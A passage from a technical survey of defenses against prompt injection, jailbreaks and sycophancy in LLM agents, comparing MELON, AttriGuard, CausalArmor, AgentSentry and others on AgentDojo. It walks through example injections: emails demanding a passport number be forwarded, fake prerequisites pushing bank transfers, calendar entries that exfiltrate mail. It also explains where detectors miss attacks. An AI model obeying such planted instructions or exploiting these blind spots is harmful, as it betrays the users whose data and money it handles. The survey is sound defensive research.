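The second prompt is much easier to obtain for this method than for a clamp, because the operator writes or optimizes both system prompts once and uses them for every request. Nobody has to decide which of a user's words are pressure and which are evidence.

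For the same reason, the contrast can't isolate an influence particular to one request. The user's story, or the email with a hidden instruction, is in both runs, so the difference between them measures the effect of the system prompt, not the effect of the suspect text. If an agent is equally likely to forward the inbox under both prompts, the subtraction doesn't change that action's score. The method suits jailbreaks better, because an operator can describe the unwanted tendency, answering dangerous requests, before seeing any particular attack.

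For sycophancy, the operator could write an opposite prompt that tells the model to defer to the user. This brings out the right tendency, but the strength $a$ then applies to everything the user contributes. Suppose that without the user's view, the model's log-odds for "dog" over "cat" are $b$, that the user's message adds $u$, and that the opposite prompt doubles the user's effect. The log-odds are then $b+u$ in the first run and $b+2u$ in the second, and the contrast gives

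$$(1+a)(b+u) - a(b+2u) = b + (1-a)\,u$$

The defense scales the user's influence by $1-a$, whether it came from insistence or from a good argument. Suppose $b = -2$. If the user only insists and this adds 3 to the log-odds, the undefended model outputs "dog", while at $a = 0.5$ the log-odds are −0.5 and the model still outputs "cat". If the user supplies real evidence that adds 5, the defended model still switches to "dog", but with odds of about 1.6 to one instead of 20 to one. At $a = 1$ the evidence has no effect. When evidence and pressure have equally strong effects, no value of $a$ separates them. This may be why guidance distorted the response to real evidence in the tests by Yang and Yeung.

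The best strength also differs between requests of the same kind. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) studied guidance in masked diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Each of its 13 tasks included some prompts that needed guidance, some that succeeded without it and some that guidance harmed. Task type explained only about 10% of the variation in when it was safe to switch guidance off. The models and goal differ from those of the defenses discussed here, but the finding suggests that tuning one strength per application would not be enough.

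### Contrasting two small models

Other defenses contrast two models instead of two prompts. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of this group, fine-tunes a copy of the large model to refuse more readily, then shifts the large model's predictions for the first few tokens towards the copy's by a fixed amount. Two methods from 2025 use small models in place of the copy.

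Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, take a model with one or 1.5 billion parameters and fine-tune a second version of it, the expert, on 36 harmful prompts with refusals and 18 ordinary ones. Both small models read the live prompt, so the defense needs no reference prompt. The difference between their logits is added to those of the large model:

$$\tilde z_t = z_t^{\text{large}} + \alpha_t\,\big(z_t^{\text{expert}} - z_t^{\text{base}}\big), \qquad \alpha_t = 10\,\big(1-e^{-10\,d_t}\big)\,e^{-0.05\,(t-1)}$$

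The strength $\alpha_t$ depends on the request and the token's position $t$. Here $d_t$ is the total difference between the probabilities that the two small models give to a list of words typical of refusals. At the first token, the strength is about 1 if the models nearly agree ($d_t = 0.01$) and 9.9 if $d_t = 0.5$. By the 21st token, the last factor has reduced either strength to 37% of its initial value.

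Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the average attack success rate over seven kinds of jailbreak:

| Large model | No defense | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

The scoring method may overstate how well SecDecoding works. It counts an attack as failed if the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, and the defense directly promotes such phrases. An answer that apologised and then complied would count as safe. The paper also reports near-perfect protection for GPT-3.5, but the attack success rates it gives for that model without the defense are identical to those for Qwen2-7B on all five attacks, which suggests a mix-up in the data.

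The advantage over a fixed strength is clearer for usefulness. On Llama 3 8B, SafeDecoding lowered the MMLU score from 64.3 to 23.4 and the helpfulness rating from 4.4 to 2.3 out of 5. SecDecoding kept them at 63.6 and 4.1. However, it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 51.9% to 43.2%.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) addresses a narrower weakness. Many models' refusals depend only on the first few words of the answer, so an attacker who can start the answer with "Sure" often gets the rest. The researchers trained a small model, TinyLlama, to recover from such openings. They first tried combining it with Llama 2 13B at one fixed strength, but a high strength made the large model worse at mathematics, and a low one gave too little protection.

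The defense uses speculative sampling, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. It tracks the match ratio, the share of the latest seven tokens that the small model drafted and the combined model accepted. When the ratio is high, the request is probably harmless, and the defense generally chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, with a small shift towards the small model. When the ratio is low, the defense also admits tokens that only the small model ranks highly, such as the start of a refusal, and shifts further towards that model.

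When 20 tokens of a harmful answer were already written, the method cut attack success from 32% to 5% on Llama 2 13B and from 69% to 10% on Vicuna-7B, while SafeDecoding barely helped on either model. The method raised Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous by less than one percentage point, as judged by another model. But Llama 2 13B's score on grade-school math problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, so switching between two strengths reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

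Both methods also depend on the small model detecting the attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if their expert fails to detect a disguised request, the two small models' predictions may differ too little to change the large model's output.

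## Re-running an agent's step with part of its input removed

To find out whether an email caused an agent's action, a defense has to change either the email or the user's request and see whether the action changes too. Contrasting two fixed system prompts can't isolate an instruction hidden in the email. This comparison is easier with agents than with chatbots. At each step, an agent's model either answers the user or proposes a tool call, which is a structured command such as "send an email" with a recipient and a text. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Before the software executes a call, a defense can run the step again on altered input and compare two short commands.

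*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email and draft a reply to each message. One message contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to the attacker. Suppose another is from Alice, asking whether Thursday works for lunch. The agent reads the inbox, then proposes two calls: a draft reply to Alice and an email to the attacker.

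One way to tell these calls apart is to re-run the step without the user's request. If the agent still proposes the email to the attacker when nobody has asked it to deal with the inbox, the instruction must have come from the inbox. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test as a defense. AttriGuard does the opposite, keeping the user's request and rewriting the emails so that they still inform the agent but no longer instruct it. If the call then disappears, it depended on those instructions. MELON therefore flags a call that appears in both runs, while AttriGuard allows it.

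### Removing the user's request

MELON relies on a pattern in successful injections. Once an injection has taken over the agent, the next action hardly depends on what the user wanted. If $T$ is the user's task, $A$ the agent's earlier actions and $O$ the tool results so far, then under a successful attack

$$P(\text{next action} \mid T, A, O) \approx P(\text{next action} \mid O)$$

In ordinary work, the left side is much larger than the right, because the action makes little sense without the request. MELON tests for this at every step:

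1. It joins all tool results so far into one text and places them under a task-neutral prompt, without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions.
2. The model proposes tool calls from this masked input, and MELON adds them to a cache of calls from earlier masked steps.
3. The model proposes its live calls from the real input.
4. MELON compares each live call with every call in the cache and stops the agent if any pair is too similar.

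In the masked run of the email example, the agent receives the inbox and a prompt unrelated to replying to anyone. It follows the attacker's instruction and proposes the email with the passport number. The agent proposes the same email in the live run, so MELON stops it before the email goes out. The draft to Alice matches nothing in the cache and would not have raised an alarm.

The task-neutral prompt presents the tool results as the contents of a file and instructs the model to summarise them. It adds that if the contents include instructions, the model should "follow them first". This is safe because nothing executes the masked run's calls. Zhu and colleagues found that when they deleted the user's request without replacing it, the model tended to treat the earlier tool results as examples to imitate and invented calls of its own. MELON may then miss an attack because the invented call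 differs from the injected one, or raise a false alarm because the invented call happens to match what the user wanted.

The cache lets MELON match tool calls that the two runs make at different steps. The live run may draft all the replies before it follows the attacker's instruction, while the masked run has no other task and follows the instruction at once. If MELON compared only calls from the same step, it might never compare the two emails sent to the attacker.

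The comparison also ignores the text that the model writes around a call, since the two runs can describe the same action in different words. MELON turns each call into a short description and uses an embedding model to convert it into a vector that represents its meaning. If $\phi(c)$ is the vector for a live call and $\phi(h)$ the vector for a cached one, MELON raises an alarm when

$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8$$

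For emails, the description includes only the recipient, and for payments only the recipient and the amount. Two emails to the attacker therefore match even if their subject lines differ.

Zhu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, Slack, banking and travel agents and plants injections in their tool results. They used GPT-4o and the most effective of four injection templates, which poses as an important message from the user. Six of 629 attacks (0.95%) succeeded against the complete system. Seventeen succeeded without the task-neutral prompt, 11 without the cache, and 109 when MELON compared full responses instead of only the tool calls. The attack success rate stayed at about 1% for any threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

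MELON intervenes only if the live run is about to carry out the injected task. A simpler detector that raised an alarm whenever the masked run proposed any call would also interrupt agents that were still doing what the user wanted, because many injections fail to divert the live run.

MELON raised false alarms on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to act on a document's contents, such as a bill or a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms reflect real security risks, because the agent would be carrying out instructions that nobody had checked. Their argument is reasonable for a list on a public web page, but less so for the bill, because the user wanted the payment that MELON prevented.

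The paper's title also calls the defense provable. The proof concerns a version with $n$ masked runs, each under a different neutral prompt, whose similarity scores the defense averages. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\theta$ the threshold, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

$$e^{-2n(\theta-\mu)^2}$$

as long as $\mu$ lies on the correct side of $\theta$. With 100 prompts and a distance of 0.2, this is about 0.03%. However, the inequality behind the bound requires the runs to err independently. Here the same model reads the same email every time, so a message that escapes detection under one prompt will probably escape under many others. The test results come from a single masked run, which the proof doesn't cover in any useful way.

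### Weakening the retrieved text

He and colleagues define how far a tool call $c$ depends on the commanding force of the retrieved text as

$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the call on the real input and $p^{(0)}(c)$ its probability when the text can supply facts but can't steer the agent. A large value means that the text is driving the call. Commercial APIs often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a cruder test and checks whether the call still appears in one reference run.

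That reference run copies the live run's earlier actions word for word and replaces only the tool results. If it started the task from the beginning, it might open the messages in another order or group its calls differently, and after a few steps the two runs would differ for reasons unrelated to any attack. Because the earlier actions are the same, the runs differ only in the wording of the retrieved text, apart from some randomness in the model.

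A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests, does the rewriting. AttriGuard offers three levels of strength, each of which includes the changes made by the weaker ones:

- The mildest level turns code-like structures into plain sentences. A data record with an amount of 100 and a recipient X becomes a sentence stating both facts.
- The middle level also turns commands into third-person reports. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report.
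- The strongest level also removes claims that one action is necessary for another, such as a claim that the agent must make a payment before it can finish its task.

The middle level is the default because too many attacks still worked at the mildest one. In the email example, the middle level turns the attacker's line into a remark that the message mentions forwarding a passport number, and Alice's question into a statement that she would like to know about Thursday. The user still wants a reply to each message, so the reference run includes a draft reply to Alice. Nothing in the user's request calls for sending anyone a passport number, so the reference run doesn't include that call, and AttriGuard blocks it.

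AttriGuard then compares the live call with the reference run's calls. If the reference run never called the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the live call. If the reference run called that tool with the same arguments, ignoring formatting, AttriGuard allows the live call. If the reference run called the tool only with different arguments, a language model is given the user's request, the live call and the reference run's calls, and judges whether the live call is consistent with the task.

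The judge is necessary because two drafts of the same reply rarely agree word for word. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, requiring exact matches reduced benign utility from 70.6% to 64.7%. But when the arguments differ, the judge's decision depends partly on plausibility, which He and colleagues wanted to avoid. They warn that an attacker can make a harmful call look like a sensible part of the task, yet the judge's instructions allow any call that is clearly a logical step towards the user's goal, even if the reference run chose a different one.

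If the agent worked only from the rewritten emails, the comparison would be unnecessary, but rewriting can lose details that the agent needs. In the same test, working this way reduced benign utility to 61.8%. The share of user tasks completed during an attack fell further, from 67.0% to 54.4%. AttriGuard therefore uses the original text in the live run and the rewritten text only for checking.

The two defenses can err in different ways on the bill, a file that lists a car rental and ends with a request to transfer the total to a certain account. MELON's masked run follows that request and produces the same payment as the live run, so MELON stops the agent. AttriGuard's reference run keeps the user's request to pay the bill, and the rewritten file should still contain the account number, so AttriGuard will probably allow the payment. It would probably also allow the payment if an attacker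 had put their own account number in the file. He and colleagues exclude such cases from what AttriGuard is meant to prevent, because the user has let an untrusted document decide where the money goes.

### Scoring each part of the input

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, combine the two tests in a numerical score. Let $C$ be the agent's full input, $Y$ the action it proposes and $X$ one part of the input, either the user's request or a single tool result. The leave-one-out score of $X$ is

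$$\Delta_X(Y; C) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the input without $X$. This has the same form as AttriGuard's control effect, but CausalArmor deletes the whole part instead of weakening it, and computes the score for the user's request as well.

Suppose an agent emails the attacker with probability 0.6 on the full input, 0.5 without the user's request and 0.001 without the attacker's message. Each part's score is the drop in the natural log of this probability when that part is removed, which is 0.18 for the request and 6.4 for the message. The message is therefore almost entirely responsible for the call.

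CausalArmor flags an untrusted span $S$ if its score exceeds that of the user's request $U$ minus a margin $\tau$:

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

The bars mean that the defense divides each score by the number of tokens in the proposed action, so that the same margin works for long and short calls. At the default $\tau = 0$, CausalArmor flags any span with more influence than the user. The division has no effect in this case because both scores have the same divisor. With a larger $\tau$, the defense also flags spans whose influence is close to the user's. It runs the test only for privileged actions, those with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or writing a file.

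On AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually had the most influence on privileged actions when there was no attack. Some harmless calls will probably still fail the test. Suppose the agent's reply to Alice has a probability of 0.8. That probability falls to 0.02 without the user's request and to 0.001 without Alice's message, since there would be nothing to reply to. Her message then scores 6.7 and the request scores 3.7, so CausalArmor flags her message if drafting counts as a privileged action.

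A flag has milder consequences in CausalArmor than in MELON. CausalArmor sends the flagged text to a sanitizer, a language model that also receives the user's request and the name of the tool the agent had chosen. The sanitizer removes instructions and keeps facts, and the agent then chooses its action again. Alice's message should be almost unchanged, so the agent can still draft the reply.

Before the agent chooses again, CausalArmor also replaces the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged span with a placeholder. Kim and colleagues show why this is needed with an example in which a user asked the agent to read and follow a landlord's notice. An attacker had added a line claiming that the file was only a preview and that the agent had to make a bank transfer to see the rest. Even with this line removed, the agent made the transfer because its earlier reasoning still included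 the claim that one was necessary. Across all their tests, masking the reasoning reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%. AttriGuard may have the same problem, because its reference run includes the live run's earlier text, including any reasoning in which the agent has already accepted the attacker's claim.

The score requires probabilities that many commercial APIs don't provide, so CausalArmor computes them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, even when a Gemini or Claude model proposed the action. The score therefore shows which part of the input would have influenced Gemma, not necessarily the model that proposed the action. Kim and colleagues tested several such substitutes for Gemini 3 Pro. Those with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks, while smaller ones missed more.

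They also derive a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds, based on one assumption about the agent and one about the sanitizer. Let $C'$ be the input after sanitizing, $S'$ the sanitized text, $Y^*$ the action the user wants and $Y$ any malicious action. The agent must prefer the right action by at least $\beta > 0$ when the suspect text is absent:

$$\log P(Y^* \mid C' \setminus S') - \log P(Y \mid C' \setminus S') \ge \beta$$

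The sanitized text must also favour the right action over the malicious one by at least $\gamma > 0$:

$$\Delta_{S'}(Y^*; C') - \Delta_{S'}(Y; C') \ge \gamma$$

Adding the two lines gives a gap of at least $\beta+\gamma$ between the log-probabilities of the right and the malicious action on the sanitized input. The malicious action's probability is then at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. Over $T$ steps with $M$ possible malicious actions,

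$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T\,M\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With ten steps, five malicious actions and $\beta+\gamma = 10$, the bound is 0.002. If $\beta+\gamma$ is 3 instead, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The bound describes the agent's safety only when detection and sanitizing have worked, and whether they work is most in doubt. If the margin test misses the injected message, nothing is sanitized, so the assumption about the sanitizer can't hold. Kim and colleagues support their assumptions with evidence that the agents had high success on ordinary tasks and that the injected text lost most of its influence after sanitizing. These results describe typical behaviour, but the assumptions have to hold at every step and for every malicious action.

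### Crossing the two tests

After each tool result, *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's next step under four conditions, which combine either the user's request or a fixed probe with either the original retrieved text or a cleaned version. It executes none of the tool calls from these test runs.

The probe prompts the model to check whether the retrieved text contains instructions for the agent. If it does, the model must copy them word for word and name the tool call they would lead to. Ordinary software then finds those words in the retrieved text and deletes them to produce the cleaned form. Unlike AttriGuard and CausalArmor, AgentSentry doesn't need a language model to rewrite the text.

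Two comparisons decide whether to raise an alarm. With the user's request in place, the agent's pending call $a$ should survive the cleaning. AgentSentry measures this as

$$S^L = \hat p_{\text{request, original}}(a) - \hat p_{\text{request, cleaned}}(a)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that propose $a$. The tests used one run per condition, so $S^L$ is 1 if the call disappears and 0 if it survives. A matching score, $S^M$, records whether the call named under the probe disappears after the cleaning. The alarm requires both scores to be positive. In the email example, the message to the attacker disappears in both comparisons, while the draft to Alice should survive, provided that the cleaned inbox leads the agent to write it the same way. AgentSentry accepts two calls as equal only if all their arguments match after normalising the format.

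Zhang and colleagues trace a case in which the user wanted a lunch appointment, but a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it and delete the evidence. The probe exposed the injected instruction at the first two checks, but the agent was only looking up a contact and creating the appointment, and it still proposed both calls when re-run on the cleaned text. At the third check, the agent proposed reading the unread email. It did not propose that call when re-run on the cleaned text, so AgentSentry raised an alarm, and the agent used the cleaned text to complete the lunch appointment.

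Some attacks take effect only several steps after the agent has read them. AgentSentry therefore also raises an alarm if the influence of the retrieved text has grown over the last three tool results, or if the agent proposes a harmful call that an earlier probe traced to injected text.

An agent can complete far more user tasks if the defense lets it continue after an alarm. On AgentDojo's office tasks, an agent running Qwen3-Max under attack completed 92.3% of user tasks with AgentSentry and 55.4% with a variant that stopped the agent at each alarm. No attack succeeded against either version. MELON also stops the agent, while AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning so the agent can continue with the user's task.

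### Static results on AgentDojo

The results below come from each system's own paper. All the attacks are static, meaning the researchers wrote them in advance. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often, especially against MELON. The attack success rates are averages over several injection templates.

| Defense | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, defended |
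|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| MELON | o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0% | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 0.5% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| CausalArmor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2% | 0.2% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
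| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% |
| AgentSentry | GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| AgentSentry | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% | 0% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| AgentSentry | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0% | 85.6% | 80.4% |

The test setups differ too much to rank these defenses. MELON's tests used 629 attack cases, while AgentSentry's used 949 from a later release of the benchmark. He et al. started with 944 cases and removed 62 that AttriGuard isn't meant to handle. Kim et al. used one standard template and two new ones, in case recent models had seen the standard one in training. Even with no defense, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 16% of the time in one paper and 26% in another. The scores without attacks are based on fewer than 100 user tasks, so a single task changes them by about a percentage point.

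Every defense nearly eliminated these attacks in its own paper, but some did much worse when other researchers tested them. He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 10.5% for MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 1.3% in the original paper. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they measured only 0.3%.

Zhang and colleagues tested all four defenses on the same tasks and three models. Average attack success rates across the models were 1.0% to 1.9% against MELON, 1.5% to 7.3% against AttriGuard and 12.0% to 13.0% against CausalArmor. No attacks succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 cases per model, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. AgentSentry also intervened on 2% to 5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 14% to 24% for MELON, 21% to 26% for AttriGuard and 45% to 66% for CausalArmor. CausalArmor's high rate fits the example of Alice's message, where it flags harmless text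 because the reply depends on it. Most of its interventions can't have ruined the task, since it still completed 68% to 71% of ordinary tasks.

This comparison comes from the developers of the winning system. It covers the whole benchmark, apparently including the kinds of cases that He and colleagues had removed, which may explain part of AttriGuard's weaker result. The averages also need care, because the percentages fit a split of the 949 cases into groups of 665, 140 and 144, with a different type of attack for each group. If so, a defense's score on one type of attack also reflects the tasks in that group.

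All of these defenses did worse on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues built 96 workflows in which the injection takes effect only after a delay, through the agent's stored memory, or from pieces spread over several documents. Attacks succeeded in 11 of these against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. Long tasks also cause false alarms, because every legitimate call has to pass the check. With Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard reduced benign utility by about 20% on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 calls.

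Newer models resist more attacks on their own, so these defenses add less protection. Static attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded only 6.5% of the time without a defense. CausalArmor reduced that rate to nearly zero, but it also reduced benign utility by about six points. For an agent that is rarely attacked, the lost utility could outweigh the added security unless real attacks are much more effective than the benchmark's templates.

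### What comparing actions gains and misses

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can usually see only text and tool calls. MELON, AttriGuard and AgentSentry need only these, so they work through an ordinary API, though they require extra model runs. A clamp requires access to the model's activations. Comparing tool calls also avoids having to match token positions between runs.

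Another advantage is that the test depends on what the text makes the agent do. He et al. give an example with no obvious attack phrase. It is a company procedure under which, after a new colleague joins Slack, someone collects the messages from all channels and sends them to an outside address for an audit. The text got past PromptArmor, a defense that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. AttriGuard doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack, as long as the call to send the messages disappears in a re-run where the procedure no longer works as an instruction.

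These defenses largely miss attacks that do harm through text alone. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed, and 48 of them needed no tool call, for example because the agent's answer persuaded the user to make an expensive purchase. In the email example, the attacker could write that a supplier has new bank details, and the agent might repeat this in its summary. The user would then make the payment, leaving the defense no tool call to check. AttriGuard does not aim to stop such attacks, and CausalArmor checks only privileged actions. AgentSentry can compare plain answers, but its main alarm requires the probe to name a tool call, so an injection meant only to produce a misleading sentence shouldn't trigger it.

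Ten of MELON's other 18 misses occurred because the live run reused information already in its input, while the masked run made a new call to fetch it, so the calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the agent invented either the information it needed or a tool.

False data can also get past a comparison of actions. Both attacks that AgentSentry missed in one set of tests presented a wrong recipient as ordinary contact information. The retrieved text contained no instructions, so there was nothing to remove, and the agent used the address because the user's task required one. Agents often have to take addresses and account numbers from the documents they read, and re-running the step doesn't show whether those details are genuine.

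## Where the reference prompt comes from when nobody supplies one

The defender wants a reference prompt that keeps everything in the input except the bad influence. To write one, the defender must already know which parts of the input are the bad influence, but the defender is running the comparison to find that out.

Influence alone doesn't identify hostile text, because agents retrieve documents so that they will affect the answer, and honest documents do affect it (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Wording doesn't identify it either. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) put the same sentence, "Calculate 24 plus 76", after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note". The sentence is an instruction in the first case and only text to summarise in the second.

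He and colleagues describe the difficulty as a circle. To measure how far an email's commanding force drove a tool call, one needs a version of the email without that force. One could make it by deleting the words that made the call likely, but finding those words requires knowing how the email drove the call. Their way out is a reference that weakens the text's power to steer any call, whichever one the agent has proposed. They define this power, the control potency, as

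$$\mathrm{CP} = \sum_{C} P(C)\,\log\frac{P(C)}{P^{(0)}(C)}$$

where $C$ runs over the possible sets of next tool calls, $P$ is their probability on the real text and $P^{(0)}$ their probability when the text can inform the agent but not steer it. AttriGuard never computes this number, which only sets a goal for its rewriting. The goal is also incomplete, because deleting the email would remove all its steering power along with every fact in it.

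### Boundaries and removable phrases

The software around an agent can track where each piece of input came from, at least until it joins the pieces into one sequence. Kim and colleagues place CausalArmor just before that point and treat each tool result as one untrusted span. *StruQ*, a defense described in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), keeps instructions and data apart for longer by passing them to the model through separate channels. Its developers trained the model to follow only the instruction channel.

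For an injected email, such a boundary is the best available starting point because it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. But it shows only who could have written the text, and it may be in the wrong place. If one tool call returns the whole inbox, Alice's question about lunch and the attacker's message are in the same span, so deleting it removes both. Deleting spans one at a time also assumes that a single span is responsible. If two emails ask for the same document, removing either leaves the other, so neither appears to matter.

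A question typed by a user has no boundaries of this kind, though sometimes the pressure is a phrase that one can cut out. In the clamp's tests on SycophancyEval, the user's wrong assertion was a phrase like that. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also work with a separable phrase, but they reverse it instead of deleting it. They add a leaning such as "I think maybe it's A" to a question, then add the opposite leaning to the same question, and score the difference as

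$$S = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{A} \mid \text{user leans towards A}) + \tau}{P(\text{A} \mid \text{user leans away from A}) + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the model picks A ten times as often when the user leans towards it. If the answer is the same under both leanings, the user's view made no difference, and nobody had to decide what a neutral wording would be. Somebody still has to know which phrase to reverse, though. Bhalla and Gligorić knew because they had added it.

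A model can also imagine the reference for itself. In one experiment, ten worked examples in the prompt led the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then what it would answer if it ignored the user. On contested yes-or-no questions with a confident user, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for leaning towards the user from 1.40 to 0.02. It over-corrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned slightly against the user, moving its average score from −0.06 to about −0.23. At that score, the model says "yes" only about 60% as often when the user leans towards yes as when the user leans towards no.

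### Rewriting the suspect text

When deletion removes too much, a second model can rewrite the text instead. *DataFilter*, which *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* also describes, reads the user's instruction together with the external text and tries to remove only what an attacker injected. Kim and colleagues argue that CausalArmor's sanitizer can better separate the trigger from legitimate information because its input includes the tool that the agent chose. However, He and colleagues consider it circular to tailor the rewrite to one tool call. CausalArmor partly avoids this circularity because its deletion test has already identified a responsible span, but the sanitizer then depends on the test having identified the right one.

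He et al. tested how strong the rewriting should be. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and the attack was a template that imitates a user message and names the tools to call.

| Rewriting | Benign utility | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 76.47% | 69.57% | 12.17% |
| Middle (default) | 70.59% | 66.96% | 0% |
| Strong | 67.65% | 67.39% | 0% |

The mild level leaves the reference too close to the live input. It doesn't change a command written in plain English, so the agent can obey the attacker in both runs, and the call passes the check.

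The strong level can remove too much from the reference. The instructions for the rewriting model include the example "Before enabling the account, you must send this link to Morgan", followed by an address. The model should reduce this to a statement that the text mentions enabling the account. That is the right result if an attacker wrote the line, but if Morgan is the administrator and the user wants the account enabled, the reference run lacks both the recipient and the link, and AttriGuard may block a message the user needed.

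The evidence is better for the first danger than for the second. The attack figures match 28 successes in 230 attempts at the mild level and none at the others. The benign utility figures match 26, 24 and 23 completed tasks out of 34, so the mild and strong levels differ by only three tasks. The share of tasks completed under attack barely changed.

The result also depends on the model that does the rewriting. Across five models, benign utility on AgentDojo's Slack tasks ranged from 73.68% to 84.21%, and attack success was at most 1.05%. He et al. attribute the weaker results to models that follow the rewriting instructions less reliably. The utility gap is small in absolute terms, since the two percentages are consistent with 14 and 16 completed tasks out of 19.

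Rewriting depends on being able to state a text's information without its commands. He and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder in environments made up only of code, where the same formal structure can carry both. For example, an agent reading an installation script learns which package it needs from the command that installs it.

### A fixed prompt or an average

MELON replaces every user request with the same task-neutral prompt, so its developers had to write only one. This works because MELON's test needs a run without the user's request. A fixed prompt can't replace anything the right answer depends on. For a pressured question, it would have to leave out the question itself, and the clamp did badly in the control test that took its reference from a different question.

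An average over many inputs has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues first copied activations between pairs of AgentDojo runs on the same task, one where the injection hijacked the agent and one where the agent resisted. Copying layer 20 activations from the resisting run lowered attack success in the hijacked runs to 15.2%. A live system can't do this because it has no run in which the agent has already resisted the attack.

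They then replaced the donor with an average. Let $d$ be a direction of length one that points from a typical resisting state to a typical hijacked one, and $\mu$ the average position of harmless prompts along it. The edit to an activation $h$ is

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\,\max(0,\; h\cdot d - \mu)\,d$$

A state at or below the average doesn't change. If $\mu = 2$ and the live state is at 5, a strength of $\lambda = 1$ moves it back to 2. This assumes that harmless requests lie at similar positions and that the attack caused anything beyond them.

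In one controlled test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Yu and colleagues used the same formula with a different direction, which points from the typical state for text given as data to the typical state for text given as an instruction. The edit reduced attack success from 46% to 26% without lowering accuracy on harmless tasks. But it used $\lambda = 32$, which would move the state in the example from 5 to −91. At that strength, the average works more as a threshold for starting the edit than as a reference for where the state should end up. Directions estimated on one kind of source, such as tool outputs, also transferred poorly to others, such as an agent's stored memory.

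### The state before the model read the text

The model's activations from before it reads retrieved text can serve as the reference. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) record the activations of the last token twice, once after the user's task alone and once after the task and the retrieved text. A simple classifier then uses the difference to decide whether the text has given the model a new task. The method, called TaskTracker, doesn't require anyone to edit the text, and assumes only that a trusted task comes first and data follows.

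They tested it on six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and measured the ROC AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned example above a random clean one. With a well-chosen layer, the AUC was at least 0.99 for every model. On a harder private collection, with long documents, several languages and code, the AUC fell to 0.934, slightly below a commercial classifier's 0.959. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. The earlier state is free of the attack, but the classifier still has to learn how much harmless documents normally change that state.

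Some harmless documents change the model's internal state a great deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B summarise ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are full of users' requests to a chatbot. On their learned measure of distance between the model's states with and without the text, clean texts averaged 0.55, poisoned texts 1.57 and these conversations 1.15. When the prompt stressed that the model should ignore any instructions in the conversation, the distance dropped to 0.54. The measure seems to reflect whether the model is treating the text as instructions, regardless of who wrote them or why.

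The earlier state is also unsuitable for copying back. It contains nothing from the attacker's message or Alice's, so a clamp that restored it would erase whatever the model had gathered from the inbox at that point.

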